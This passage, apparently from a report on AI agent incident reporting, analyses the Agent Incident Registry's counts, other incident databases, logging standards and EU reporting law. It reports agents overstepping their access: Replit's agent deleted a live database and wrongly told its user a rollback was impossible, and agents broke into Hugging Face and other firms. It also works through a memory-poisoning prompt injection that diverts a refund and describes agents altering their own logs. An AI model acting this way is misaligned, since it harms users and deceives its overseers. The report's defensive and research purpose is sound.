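The three questions that CISA answers would not help Lemkin much, because two of them are about attackers. A decision tree for operational failures could instead start with whether the agent still has the access it misused, followed by whether anyone can undo the damage and whether the damage affects outsiders. On 18 July 2025, the first answer alone would have been a good reason to cut off the agent's access to the live database. The second answer would have been wrong at first, because the agent had told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. People using such a tree would need to check an agent's claims about the damage it caused and answer the questions again as they learn more.

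### Measuring actual loss

A scale of actual loss would rate the incident, while CVSS would still rate the vulnerability. The loss scale could use hours of downtime, unrecovered records, repair costs and the number of outside parties affected, all of which can be measured whether or not there was an attacker.

| Case | Published CVSS score | Known loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ruflo flaw | 10 | No victim named |
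| EchoLeak | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from NIST | None known |
| Amazon Q release | 4.0 under version 3.1 | None apparent |
| Replit deletion | None | One customer's live database, for about a day |
| PocketOS deletion | None | Rental firms' bookings, until Railway recovered the data |

Of these five cases, only those with no known victim have a score, so a company that ranked its problems by CVSS alone would never address the deletions.

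But a loss scale would be a poor guide to what needs fixing. EchoLeak would score zero because it hurt no one, although Microsoft was right to fix it. The score would also depend on luck. Lemkin lost little because the rollback worked, but the same mistake on a service without one could have destroyed a business. A company that learned only from its losses would treat these two cases as different problems.

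Different kinds of loss are also hard to compare. Ten thousand leaked emails might be worse than a day without bookings, or much less serious, depending on what the emails contained. A single total would need weights for privacy, money and time, which would be as open to dispute as those in AIVSS. Listing the losses separately would be more honest.

Often nobody knows the loss, as with the emails that postmark-mcp copied. A scale needs a separate entry for "unknown", because treating missing information as zero would rank that theft alongside the Amazon Q release, whose planted code never worked.

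## The Agent Incident Registry and the problem of counting

The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) has entries for both EchoLeak and the Replit deletion. Each record shows whether a real party suffered a consequence, but AIR doesn't score severity. It marks details as unknown when the sources don't establish them. Kumar and colleagues, who built the registry, analysed the 487 records it held on 5 September 2026.

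Enkrypt AI's website for the registry, *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), describes it as "CVE for agent incidents". Like CVE numbers, AIR numbers are permanent and give people a common name for a case. But a CVE number always refers to a vulnerability, while an AIR number can refer to an event, a campaign of attacks, a coordinated advisory or a single flaw. According to the website, each event gets one record, but the rules Kumar and colleagues applied are more complicated.

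### From 602 candidates to 487 records

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including older incident databases, CVE records, researchers' write-ups, threat reports, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates, many of them duplicates. To find the duplicates, they compared identifiers, quotations, dates and titles, and a curator checked every proposed match. Merging them removed 115 candidates.

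Every record needs at least one source that the team retrieved and a word-for-word quotation from it that establishes the event or flaw. Another 52 leads had no retrievable source, so the team quarantined them and excluded them from all counts. The team preferred sources close to the event, such as a supplier or a court. It rated 457 records as high confidence and 30, which rely on secondary reports, as medium.

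Meeting the evidence rule shows that somebody made a claim, but the claim could still be false. For example, a record could quote SaaStr's count of the executives in Lemkin's database, even though nobody else has checked the count.

The registry never changes an AIR number or reuses it for another case. If two records turn out to describe the same event, the discarded number becomes an alias for the one that remains, so old citations still work.

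The rules for merging and splitting records have a large effect on the total. A campaign gets one record however many malicious packages or victims it involves. A flaw and the later attacks that exploit it get separate records only if the attacks have their own source and raise their own question about harm. If criminals had used EchoLeak against a bank and the bank had reported it, the theft would probably have had its own record. But if postmark-mcp copied a shop's password emails, the shop would probably share a record with every other victim of the package.

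### Separate fields for discovery, action and harm

A record has one field for how the event became public, with four possible values:

- **In the wild:** someone observed a real attack, an attempt or misuse.
- **Safety failure:** something went wrong without an adversary to trigger it.
- **Responsible disclosure:** someone reported a flaw in a product that was already in use.
- **Research demonstration:** researchers showed that something was possible.

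Another field records who or what acted. The agent itself may have acted, the AI may have been the target, a person may have acted on the AI's output, or someone may only have got the AI to produce a response. A third field records the harm that actually occurred, and a fourth records how independently the system acted during the event, regardless of how it was advertised.

| Field | EchoLeak (AIR-2025-0039) | Replit deletion (AIR-2025-0061) |
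|---|---|---|
| How it became public | Responsible disclosure | Safety failure |
| Who or what acted | The agent | The agent |
| Realised harm | No | Yes |
| Autonomy | Assistant, because Copilot was answering a user's question | Semi-autonomous, because the agent ran several commands without approval for each |

Kumar and colleagues explain the harm and autonomy labels for both cases. The other two rows follow from their definitions. Copilot counts as having acted because it requested the image without anyone choosing to send the data.

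Classifying discovery and harm separately is useful because a demonstration can harm people. In one demonstration from 2026, the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 users who hadn't consented. AIR records this as realised harm, along with four other cases that came from research or responsible disclosure.

The discovery field is less suited to mixed cases. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to be a safety failure, because nobody directed OpenAI's agents to attack, but it also fits "in the wild", because Hugging Face had observed a real attack. Whichever value a curator chose, someone searching for the other would miss the case.

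AIR's records lack much of the information needed to explain an event. The sources for 390 of the 487 records don't show whether a safeguard worked, and AIR lists the level of tool access as unknown in every record. Access was central to both the Replit and PocketOS deletions. Marking it as unknown is still better than assuming an agent had no limits because a news story didn't mention any.

### What the harm figures measure

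Overall, 184 of the 487 records (38%) involve realised harm, but the share depends almost entirely on how the events became public.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The unprompted mistakes that become public are mostly those that cause harm, so the registry's figure does not mean that 95% of all such mistakes do. If an agent nearly deletes a database, its user may tell a colleague, but there is seldom a news story to quote. The low figure for responsible disclosures is also unsurprising, since researchers report flaws so that suppliers can fix them before anyone is harmed.

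The 92 safety failures also include many that have nothing to do with language models, because AIR covers physical machines that act autonomously, such as driverless vehicles. In Kumar and colleagues' breakdown by autonomy, a generative AI system acted in only 38 of the safety failures, 34 of them with realised harm. For cases like Replit, 38 is therefore a more relevant count than 92. Another 44 failures involved other kinds of system, and in the remaining ten the agent wasn't the one that acted.

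Kumar and colleagues base their main results on the 336 records of all kinds in which a generative system acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. A standard 95% interval for this share is 20% to 29%, but it assumes the records are independent. Many come from the same websites, so the team also resampled the data 10,000 times, keeping records from the same website together. This widened the interval to 15% to 38%.

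The security blog Embrace The Red supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Excluding them raises the share of records with realised harm to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. A single blogger can therefore lower the share, and make agents look less harmful, by publishing more demonstrations.

### The apparent effect of autonomy

Realised harm appears in 8% of the records on assistants and 54% of those on fully autonomous systems. The share of records that come from real events, meaning attacks in the wild and safety failures, rises with autonomy in much the same way, so these figures may not show that more autonomous agents do more harm.

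| Autonomy | Records with realised harm | Records that come from real events |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 7 of 83 (8%) |
| Needs approval for important actions | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 52 of 169 (31%) |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 33 of 59 (56%) |

Most records on assistants describe flaws that researchers found, while most on fully autonomous systems describe things that went wrong in use. Among safety failures, all four records on assistants involved harm, compared with 13 of the 16 on fully autonomous systems.

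Kumar and colleagues also calculated what the shares would be across the whole catalogue if each group had the same mix of disclosure routes. The shares were then 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, in the order of the table, so most of the difference disappeared. The adjustment is rough because some of the groups it relies on contain only one or two records. An agent that acts alone may well be more dangerous, but these records can't show whether it is.

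### Overlapping OWASP codes

AIR also gives each record codes from OWASP's list of ten agent risks. The 451 records within the list's scope have a total of 964 codes, and 350 have more than one. If the Replit deletion is listed under both tool misuse and rogue agents, adding up the category totals counts it twice.

Kumar and colleagues coded 175 records solely by applying their own rules to other fields in the same record, so those codes aren't entirely independent judgements either. A strong link between a code and one of those fields might therefore reflect the rules more than the incidents.

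Kumar and colleagues themselves rule out using the codes to estimate how common each risk is. Enkrypt AI nevertheless suggests that the registry could turn a claim such as "goal hijack accounts for most in-the-wild agent incidents" into a simple query. The result would describe only the incidents recorded in the registry.

### The missing denominator

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of chances to fail. For Replit, the chances to fail might be all the sessions in which its agent could have deleted a live database. AIR doesn't have this number for any product, and its count of failures is incomplete because many never become public.

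The 24% figure is the share of harmful cases among the disclosures that one team found and accepted. It is not the probability that an agent will cause harm, or that a failure will turn out to be harmful. Comparisons between suppliers have the same problem, since a company that publishes its flaws will have more records than one that does not.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. If the harmful share rose next year, agents might have become more dangerous, or researchers might have published fewer demonstrations. Each record also counts equally, whatever the scale of the incident, so a malware campaign with thousands of downloads has the same weight as the incident involving Lemkin's one database.

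### Who assigned the labels

One curator made or settled the initial labels in AIR. A second person then reviewed all 487 records with the existing labels visible. This is a good way to catch slips, but it doesn't show whether two people working separately would have chosen the same labels, so Kumar and colleagues report no agreement statistic. According to the website, a rule engine classifies records before a curator reviews them. If so, the curator may also have started from a suggested label.

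Independent raters can disagree a lot. In a pilot described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately rated the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Deciding whether any harm occurred should be easier than rating its severity, but deciding who or what acted can be difficult, and AIR marks that label as debatable in 113 records. AIR reports that 33% of the records in which an agent acted were harmful, but the figure could be anywhere from 27% to 42%, depending on how the debatable labels are resolved.

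Kumar and colleagues searched in English, so they probably missed incidents reported only in other languages. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. The company benefits if agents look dangerous, although separating realised harm from demonstrations makes the total less alarming. They plan a correction process independent of the employer, but it wasn't running when they froze the data.

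### What the general databases count

Four other collections cover AI incidents of every kind, from deepfake scams to wrongful arrests.

The AI Incident Database separates events from the documents about them. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. A news story or court filing about it is a report, and a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone is an issue. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed separating incidents from issues after cases that didn't qualify as incidents had piled up in the review queue. The split follows databases in aviation and computer security.

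The guide normally treats a proof of concept as an issue. EchoLeak fits this rule, since the AI Incident Database holds an article about it, Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025), but shows no incident number. Another Copilot vulnerability, which affected audit logs, is listed as Incident 1218, possibly because an unreliable log is a problem for customers even if nobody attacks them.

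The AI Incident Database lists the Replit deletion as *Incident 1152*, with five reports attached. The entry names the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved, but it has no separate field for how independently the agent acted. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that editors fill in such basic fields for nearly every incident, while the optional classifications of causes and harms are patchy.

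The OECD's monitor counts clusters of news articles. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort the clusters into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The monitor adds new articles to a cluster for four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the monitor could easily have counted it twice.

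The models don't always distinguish demonstrations from actual harm. The OECD entry *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) labels a Copilot flaw that Microsoft patched in August 2026 as an incident, on the grounds that the demonstration indicated "realized harm or at least a direct pathway to harm". AIR wouldn't count a demonstration as harm unless it affected a real party. The OECD's Replit entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), describes the data loss as permanent, although the rollback worked.

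AIAAIC, a collection that people curate by hand, includes controversies as well as incidents, so a public dispute can qualify. The MIT AI Incident Tracker doesn't collect its own cases. It uses language models to add causes, types of risk and severity ratings to incidents from the AI Incident Database, with 1,600 processed so far according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*

| Collection | What it counts | What it records |
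|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near harms | Date, developer, deployer, harmed parties and systems, with optional classifications |
| OECD monitor | Clusters of news articles about incidents or hazards | Harm, severity, people affected and country |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies | Risk, harm, sector, system and governance |
| MIT tracker | Incidents from the AI Incident Database | Cause, type of risk and severity |
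| AIR | Events, campaigns, advisories and flaws | Who acted, autonomy, how it started, safeguards and realised harm |

Kumar and colleagues argue that AIR is the only one of the five that requires details of how an agent failed. This is an advantage when the sources contain those details. In many cases they don't, and a required field marked "unknown" is no more informative than an optional one left blank.

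### Why the totals differ

By March 2026, the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to Krawczyk and colleagues. People sometimes confuse the two counts. Globaia, for example, compares more than 14,000 entries in the OECD monitor with "over 5,000" in the AI Incident Database, a figure that matches the number of reports rather than incidents.

The number of recorded incidents also depends on what editors choose to look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo found by deliberately searching older local news. Only 11 of the 148 are in the group for agents and cybersecurity. Even that group mixes an agent that tried to delete its user's emails with phishing sites that criminals allegedly built using Gemini.

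Booth (2026) writes in TIME that AI incident reports rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The increase could reflect more harm, more press coverage or more work by editors. The OECD interprets its own data more cautiously in *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which tracks each theme's share of media coverage.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), published by the data-security company Cyera, counts agent failures without attackers. Halamish and Tokarev began with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude to clean and group the records, then reviewed them manually, and found 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an autonomous AI system caused harm in a company's live systems with no attacker involved.

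AIR has 92 safety failures, about half as many, although its data run three months longer. Differences in sources and rules could explain much of the gap. Cyera drew on community threads and cites problems that individual users reported on GitHub. It also took a broad view of what an agent does. One of its examples is a customer-service chatbot at Sears whose records were exposed through a publicly accessible database. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, a leak caused by ordinary access controls would not count as an AI incident if no AI component contributed.

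Cyera's three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218, more than its total of 188. Some cases may be in two categories, but Halamish and Tokarev don't say so. They also report 65 deletions in the text but 69 in a chart. Either figure supports their finding that deletions by coding agents are a large part of the problem, but neither is precise enough to measure a small change.

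| Source | What one unit is | Total |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | A cluster of news articles | Over 14,000 |
| Cyera, before filtering | A public report | 7,246 |
| AI Incident Database | A document about an incident | 5,499 |
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm | 1,366 |
| AIR | A disclosed event, campaign, advisory or flaw | 487 |
| Cyera, after filtering | A case relevant to businesses | 344 |
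| Cyera | A business case with no attacker | 188 |
| AIR | A safety failure | 92 |
| AIR | A safety failure in which a generative system acted | 38 |

Halamish and Tokarev also report a trend, with 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a jump from December, which they attribute to companies letting agents act unattended. That may be right, but growth in the number of people using coding agents and posting about their failures could have produced the same increase. Nobody can separate these explanations without knowing how many agents were running.

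A survey does have a denominator, but it is the number of organisations surveyed. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by the agent-security company Zenity, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. A company with one incident counts the same as a company with a hundred, and the figure doesn't show how often an individual agent fails.

### Lessons from aviation and breach databases

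Kumar and colleagues took several precautions from older fields. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports, combines multiple reports of one event into a single incident. NASA also warns that these reports can't show how often incidents happen or establish a reliable trend. The VERIS Community Database, a public collection of data breaches, carries a warning that disclosure laws affect which breaches it contains. In AIR, Kumar and colleagues merge duplicates, define what they count and make no claims about frequency. They also keep a record's number separate from its classification, as CVE and CWE do, so a curator can correct a label without breaking citations.

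Aviation also has a denominator for its accident counts, which agents lack. According to the AI Incident Database, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The mileage comes from records of ordinary flights, not accident reports. For agents, the equivalent might be completed tasks or tool calls, including uneventful ones, and only the companies that run agents could supply those numbers. They would also have to report failures consistently, or a company could lower its apparent failure rate by reporting fewer of them.

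AIR is more useful for checking what a safety test leaves out, which doesn't require a rate. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a test of how agents handle indirect prompt injection. In all 1,054 of InjecAgent's cases, an attacker's instruction arrives in a tool's response. The cases cover only three of the 12 kinds of system in AIR: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents. An agent could pass every case and still delete a live database unprompted, and a single record like Replit's is enough to show that the test doesn't cover this.

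## What an agent incident report has to record

Telling whether an incident was an attack or a malfunction often requires details that only the company running the agent has. For example, every record in the Agent Incident Registry lists the level of tool access as unknown. Better categories wouldn't supply such details. Someone has to record them while the agent is running and be willing to share them afterwards.

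### A list of 17 elements from 23 experts

In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues used the views of their 23 experts to list 17 elements for reports on attacked agents. The elements fall into three groups: the agent's steps (trajectory), what it can do to its surroundings (capabilities), and the models or other agents it combines (components).

| Group | Element | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
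| Trajectory | Message histories | What did the user and the agent write to each other? |
| Trajectory | Reasoning tokens | What text did the model produce while working out what to do? |
| Trajectory | Data provenance | Where did outside information come from, and which version was it? |
| Trajectory | Data reads and writes | What did the agent read, and what did it change, including in its memory? |
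| Trajectory | Theoretical autonomy | What could it do without asking anyone? |
| Trajectory | Effective autonomy | What did it do without asking anyone? |
| Capabilities | Defined trust boundaries | Which people, data and components should the system have trusted, and how far? |
| Capabilities | Available tools | Which tools could it have used, and in which versions? |
| Capabilities | Effective tool use | Which tools did it call, with what arguments, and what came back? |
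| Capabilities | Interaction with the operating system | What did it do to the machine it ran on? |
| Capabilities | Agent identity | Whose permissions did it act with? |
| Capabilities | Delegation chain | Who gave the original order, and who passed it on? |
| Capabilities | Authentication tokens | Which credentials did it use? |
| Components | Defined multi-agent architecture | Which agents was the system supposed to contain, and what was each one for? |
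| Components | Actual multi-agent architecture | Which agents took part this time? |
| Components | Orchestration protocols | What rules governed how the agents divided the work? |
| Components | Communication logs | What messages did the agents send each other? |

Several elements come in pairs because what an agent could do often differs from what it did. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this with Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use. In the PocketOS case, a list of the tools available to Cursor's agent might have included only a command line. The more useful fact is that the agent sent Railway a delete request, using a token that Crane had created for managing web domains.

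Effective autonomy matters most when a person was nominally in charge. For example, a programmer might approve agent-written code that exposes private data, or the agent might release the same code overnight with nobody watching. The report also has to record identity and delegation, including whether the agent acted with its user's access or through its own account. Without this information, an investigator can't tell whether the agent bypassed an access control or simply had too much access.

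Even a complete log can be hard to use. A browser agent's log might record a click at a point on a web page, but the investigator needs to know that the agent pressed "approve". Pustozerova and colleagues treat this "semantic gap" as an open research problem. They also want messages between agents to be recorded, because a system can fail even though each part works as expected. Without such messages, nobody would know that one of OpenAI's agents went ahead at Hugging Face after another had posted "GO".

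The list covers little besides the agent, with no element for the attacker, the harm or how anyone noticed the problem. It also has no entry for the model's exact version, although that could go under the architecture. Formats for reporting harm have a different gap. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the OECD's common format has 29 fields, including who suffered harm, but none on attackers or their ability to exploit a weakness. A report on a mixed case would need information on both the harm and the attack. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which elements should be mandatory, because too much paperwork could itself cause failures.

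### A refund that went to the wrong account

Suppose the dental practice in Leeds lets its agent pay refunds. On 2 March, a stranger sends the practice an email with hidden text telling the agent to remember that all refunds go through a "clearing account". The agent saves this in its long-term memory. On 20 March, the receptionist asks the agent to refund a patient £180. The agent looks up its note and pays the stranger.

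With a full log, an investigator can see when the agent wrote the note to its memory and which email it came from. The incident was an attack that belongs under ASI06, memory and context poisoning, in OWASP's list. If the product lets any incoming email write to the agent's memory, it may also have a vulnerability that warrants a CVE number.

If the practice had kept the messages and payment records but not the memory log, the conversation on 20 March would look innocent. The receptionist asked for a refund, and the agent used its authorised access to make one payment to an account nobody recognises. The investigator would probably conclude that the model had made up the account number and classify the incident as an operational failure under ASI02 (tool misuse). The practice might then tell the agent to be more careful with account numbers, but the note would still be in its memory and the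 next refund would go to the thief too.

Recording which payment tool the agent used can make the same difference. Suppose there was no email, and the agent gave the correct account number to a tool that secretly replaced it, much as postmark-mcp added a recipient to every email. If the report includes the tool's package name and version and what the agent sent, readers can recognize a supply-chain attack (ASI04), and other practices can check whether they have the same package. If the report records only that the agent "used a payment tool", the agent looks careless and the package stays in use.

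A missing log can also make a malfunction look like an attack. If the model really had made up the account number, the vendor could suggest that an outsider had tampered with the agent's memory, and the practice would have no evidence to disprove this.

### Ezell and colleagues' framework and MITRE's form

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the possible causes of an incident and ask what evidence would confirm each one. They borrow from the methods that aviation investigators use for human error, and sort causes into three types:

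- System factors are present before the agent starts work, such as poor training data, bad standing instructions or a fault in the harness.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page that contains a prompt injection.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice information, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. The term covers only what an agent visibly gets wrong and doesn't assume that it thinks like a person.

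One incident can have causes of all three types. In the Leeds case, the harness allowed email content into memory, the email contained an attacker's text, and the agent treated a stranger's message as the practice's policy.

Pustozerova and colleagues describe Ezell and colleagues' framework as one for non-security incidents, but it covers prompt injection and its case study is EchoLeak. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's harness had let the attacker's instructions in and the private data out. They couldn't tell whether the model had misidentified the attacker's text as a user request, or had identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. These are different faults and might need different repairs. The model's reasoning text could help show which fault occurred, but such text doesn't always reflect what led to an action.

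Ezell and colleagues also separate what a company should report from what it should keep for investigators. The report would include redacted logs, the exact version of the model and system, and a description of each tool. The company would keep the full logs, a history of changes to the system, and details such as what was in a shopping cart before and after the agent used it. For serious incidents, investigators might also need access to the model itself to run the same version under the same conditions.

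MITRE's form collects much less information. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes four groups of information: the affected AI artifacts, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. The form builds on STIX 2.1, a standard format for exchanging information about security threats. According to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024), MITRE kept the number of required fields small so that more people would report incidents. Organisations that submit an incident can join a group that receives anonymised data about other incidents.

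| Information | Pustozerova and colleagues | Ezell and colleagues | MITRE's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affected AI system | Yes, in detail | Yes, with the exact version | Yes |
| Users | Who gave the order and whose permissions applied | Anonymised user and session identifiers | Affected users |
| Tool calls and reasoning | Yes | Yes | Not a group of its own |
| Memory reads and writes | Yes | Not separately | Not a group of its own |
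| The attacker | No element | Only as malicious input | Yes |
| How someone detected it | No element | No separate item | Yes |

A description of the affected AI system is the only item that all three clearly share. They also share some information about users, but MITRE wants to know whom the incident affected, while Pustozerova and colleagues want to know on whose authority the agent acted. An investigator in Leeds who filled in only the four groups on MITRE's form could easily leave out the note of 2 March. But a small practice is more likely to complete a short form than to collect 17 kinds of record, and an incomplete report is usually better than none.

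### What companies disclose in practice

Public disclosures contain far less than any of these proposals requires. Manifold Security keeps a ledger of incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that on 30 October 2026 the ledger held 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. Only about 14 (24%) came with a full account of the root cause, and only about seven (12%) came with the exact model and version. Companies did not fully reveal 92% of the "core details" of their agents' setup, which include the developer's instructions and the reasoning settings.

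Manifold sells security for AI systems, so it benefits if disclosure looks poor. Deciding what counts as a "full" account also takes some judgement. The finding about versions is probably the most reliable, because it depends only on whether a disclosure includes the exact version.

The median time from the agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days. This includes any time before the company noticed the problem, so it doesn't show how long companies knew about a problem before disclosing it. The ledger also can't include incidents that nobody has disclosed yet, and adding those would make the typical delay longer. Hal Lonas of the identity-verification company Trulioo told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", but said that the right delay depends on the type of incident and how long the company needs to close any vulnerabilities.

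Evidence can be lost when a company is slow to disclose an incident. Organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days, according to the Mitiga executive who criticised the US agencies' practices in TechRadar. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government that its agent had breached a Medicare portal, which would leave less than a week to save the earliest records. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May 2026. By then, a victim that kept logs for 90 days would have deleted the ones it needed to find out what the agent had done.

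### Trade secrets, attackers and altered logs

Companies have some good reasons to withhold information. The full log of the Leeds refund would contain patients' names and bank details, and perhaps information about their treatment. European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, but an investigator can't know in advance which email will matter. Some customers also have agreements under which the AI company stores none of their data by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a thorough investigation may be impossible in such cases.

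Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle to incident reporting with AI than with most software. As Bieringer and colleagues explain, the CVE system mainly covers publicly available programs, and people can share and inspect the flawed part even if a company owns the code. Attacks on AI systems usually work through the data or the model, which owners keep confidential. Without access to them, an outsider may be unable to repeat the attack or check whether a fix works.

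A detailed report can also help attackers. Bieringer and colleagues warn that publishing a weakness may draw more attackers to systems that are still vulnerable. This is a particular problem for prompt injection because a working attack may be a paragraph of text that anyone can copy.

Pustozerova and colleagues add less obvious risks. An attacker might break into a company that has to report incidents just to make it reveal secrets in its report. Publishing only totals doesn't fully solve this. If a monthly total is four, a competitor that filed three of those reports can attribute the rest of the figures to the company that filed the fourth. Long reports also give people more places to hide stolen information, and an agent that helps to write or analyse them may itself have vulnerabilities.

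The agent may also be able to change the log. A hijacked agent could delete the entry for 2 March, and an attacker who knows what a reporting scheme records could design an attack that leaves no trace in those records. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want logs that resist tampering or at least show signs of it. The executive in TechRadar recommends keeping records out of the agent's reach and treating the agent's own account as an unverified claim. In the PocketOS case, this would mean starting with Railway's record of the delete request rather than the agent's written "confession".

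### Tiered access and non-punitive reporting

One answer to these problems is to vary the detail by reader. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest basing it on whether a report is for the public, for reproducing the incident or for a court. For standard reports, they recommend fixed categories instead of free text, with enough incidents in each category that nobody can identify a company from a rare combination. This protects privacy but loses some of the explanation. A public entry might read "memory: altered by outside content", which is enough to classify the Leeds refund but not for another supplier to test its own product.

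MITRE already has a version of tiered access. Liaghati and Baker (2024) explain that organisations submit incidents under a data-sharing agreement, MITRE keeps the details in a protected database, a trusted community can receive anonymised versions, and dashboards can show overall trends. Bieringer and colleagues want an independent third party to oversee reporting and advise those affected. Restricting access means the public has to take the findings on trust, so Ezell and colleagues call for safeguards such as releasing part of the data or publishing regular reports on trends.

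Aviation offers a way to encourage honest reports. Under EU Regulation 376/2014, some reports are mandatory and others voluntary, organisations must remove identifying details, and the principle of "just culture" protects people who report from punishment. Pustozerova and colleagues take this as evidence that reporting can be mandatory while the person reporting is treated leniently. The comparison is limited because just culture mostly protects individuals, such as a pilot who admits to misreading an instrument. An AI company that reports its own product may worry more about lawsuits and lost customers, and victims might reasonably object to protecting it from either.

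Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a draft scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system. It was proposed by an industry coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. Where appropriate, they would publish the basic facts within 30 days, with an update on repairs within 90. They would also preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials, which cover much of the experts' list.

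Members would have to report an agent that gets into someone else's system without authorisation, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. The break-in at Hugging Face clearly qualifies. The malicious package from Anthropic's agent probably does too, because under the draft, believing an environment was simulated "does not remove the duty to report it". The Replit deletion fits none of these descriptions, since the agent stayed inside its customer's app and leaked nothing.

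Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that the harness is the agent's "flight recorder". The comparison fits what a harness can record, but an aircraft's recorder is sealed, while a harness often runs on the same machine as the agent's command line. Its log is therefore trustworthy only if the agent can't edit it. SAFE also lacks the legal protection that aviation gives people who report incidents. Its backers expect companies to take part anyway, because security teams are used to sharing information about threats.

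### When Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. As Pustozerova and colleagues point out, an attack that compromises an agent triggers this duty only if it leads to one of these results.

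CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's guide that Microsoft promotes, gives an agent that ranks job applicants as an example of a system that may be high-risk. If hidden text in one CV made such an agent reject every applicant over 50, its provider would probably have to report the incident under Article 73, because EU law restricts age discrimination in hiring. If a researcher found the same flaw before anyone applied, Article 73 would not require a report, although the flaw might well qualify for a CVE number.

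The reporting duty in Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little effect before December 2027. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Under the amended text of the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that obligations the amendments don't address keep their old dates, so the reporting duty wasn't postponed. But according to CMS, the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear which providers the duty binds until those rules apply.

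The practical details are also unsettled. The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The Act's logging rules, which are among those postponed, require companies to keep logs for at least six months but don't specifically require them to record tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short if an attacker plants false information gradually.

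The main incidents in the four groups of cases all happened before August 2026, so Article 73 covered none of them. Most would probably still fall outside it if they happened after the postponed rules take effect.

| Case | Why Article 73 would probably not apply |
|---|---|
| mcp-remote | An ordinary software flaw with no known victim |
| EchoLeak | No known harm, and everyday use of Copilot isn't high-risk, according to CMS |
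| Amazon Q release | The planted code failed |
| postmark-mcp | Leaked email may breach privacy rights, but a tool for sending email isn't a high-risk AI system |
| Replit and PocketOS deletions | Real losses, but general coding agents aren't on the high-risk list |
| Hugging Face break-in | Real losses, but the agents were taking a test of hacking skills, which isn't a high-risk use |

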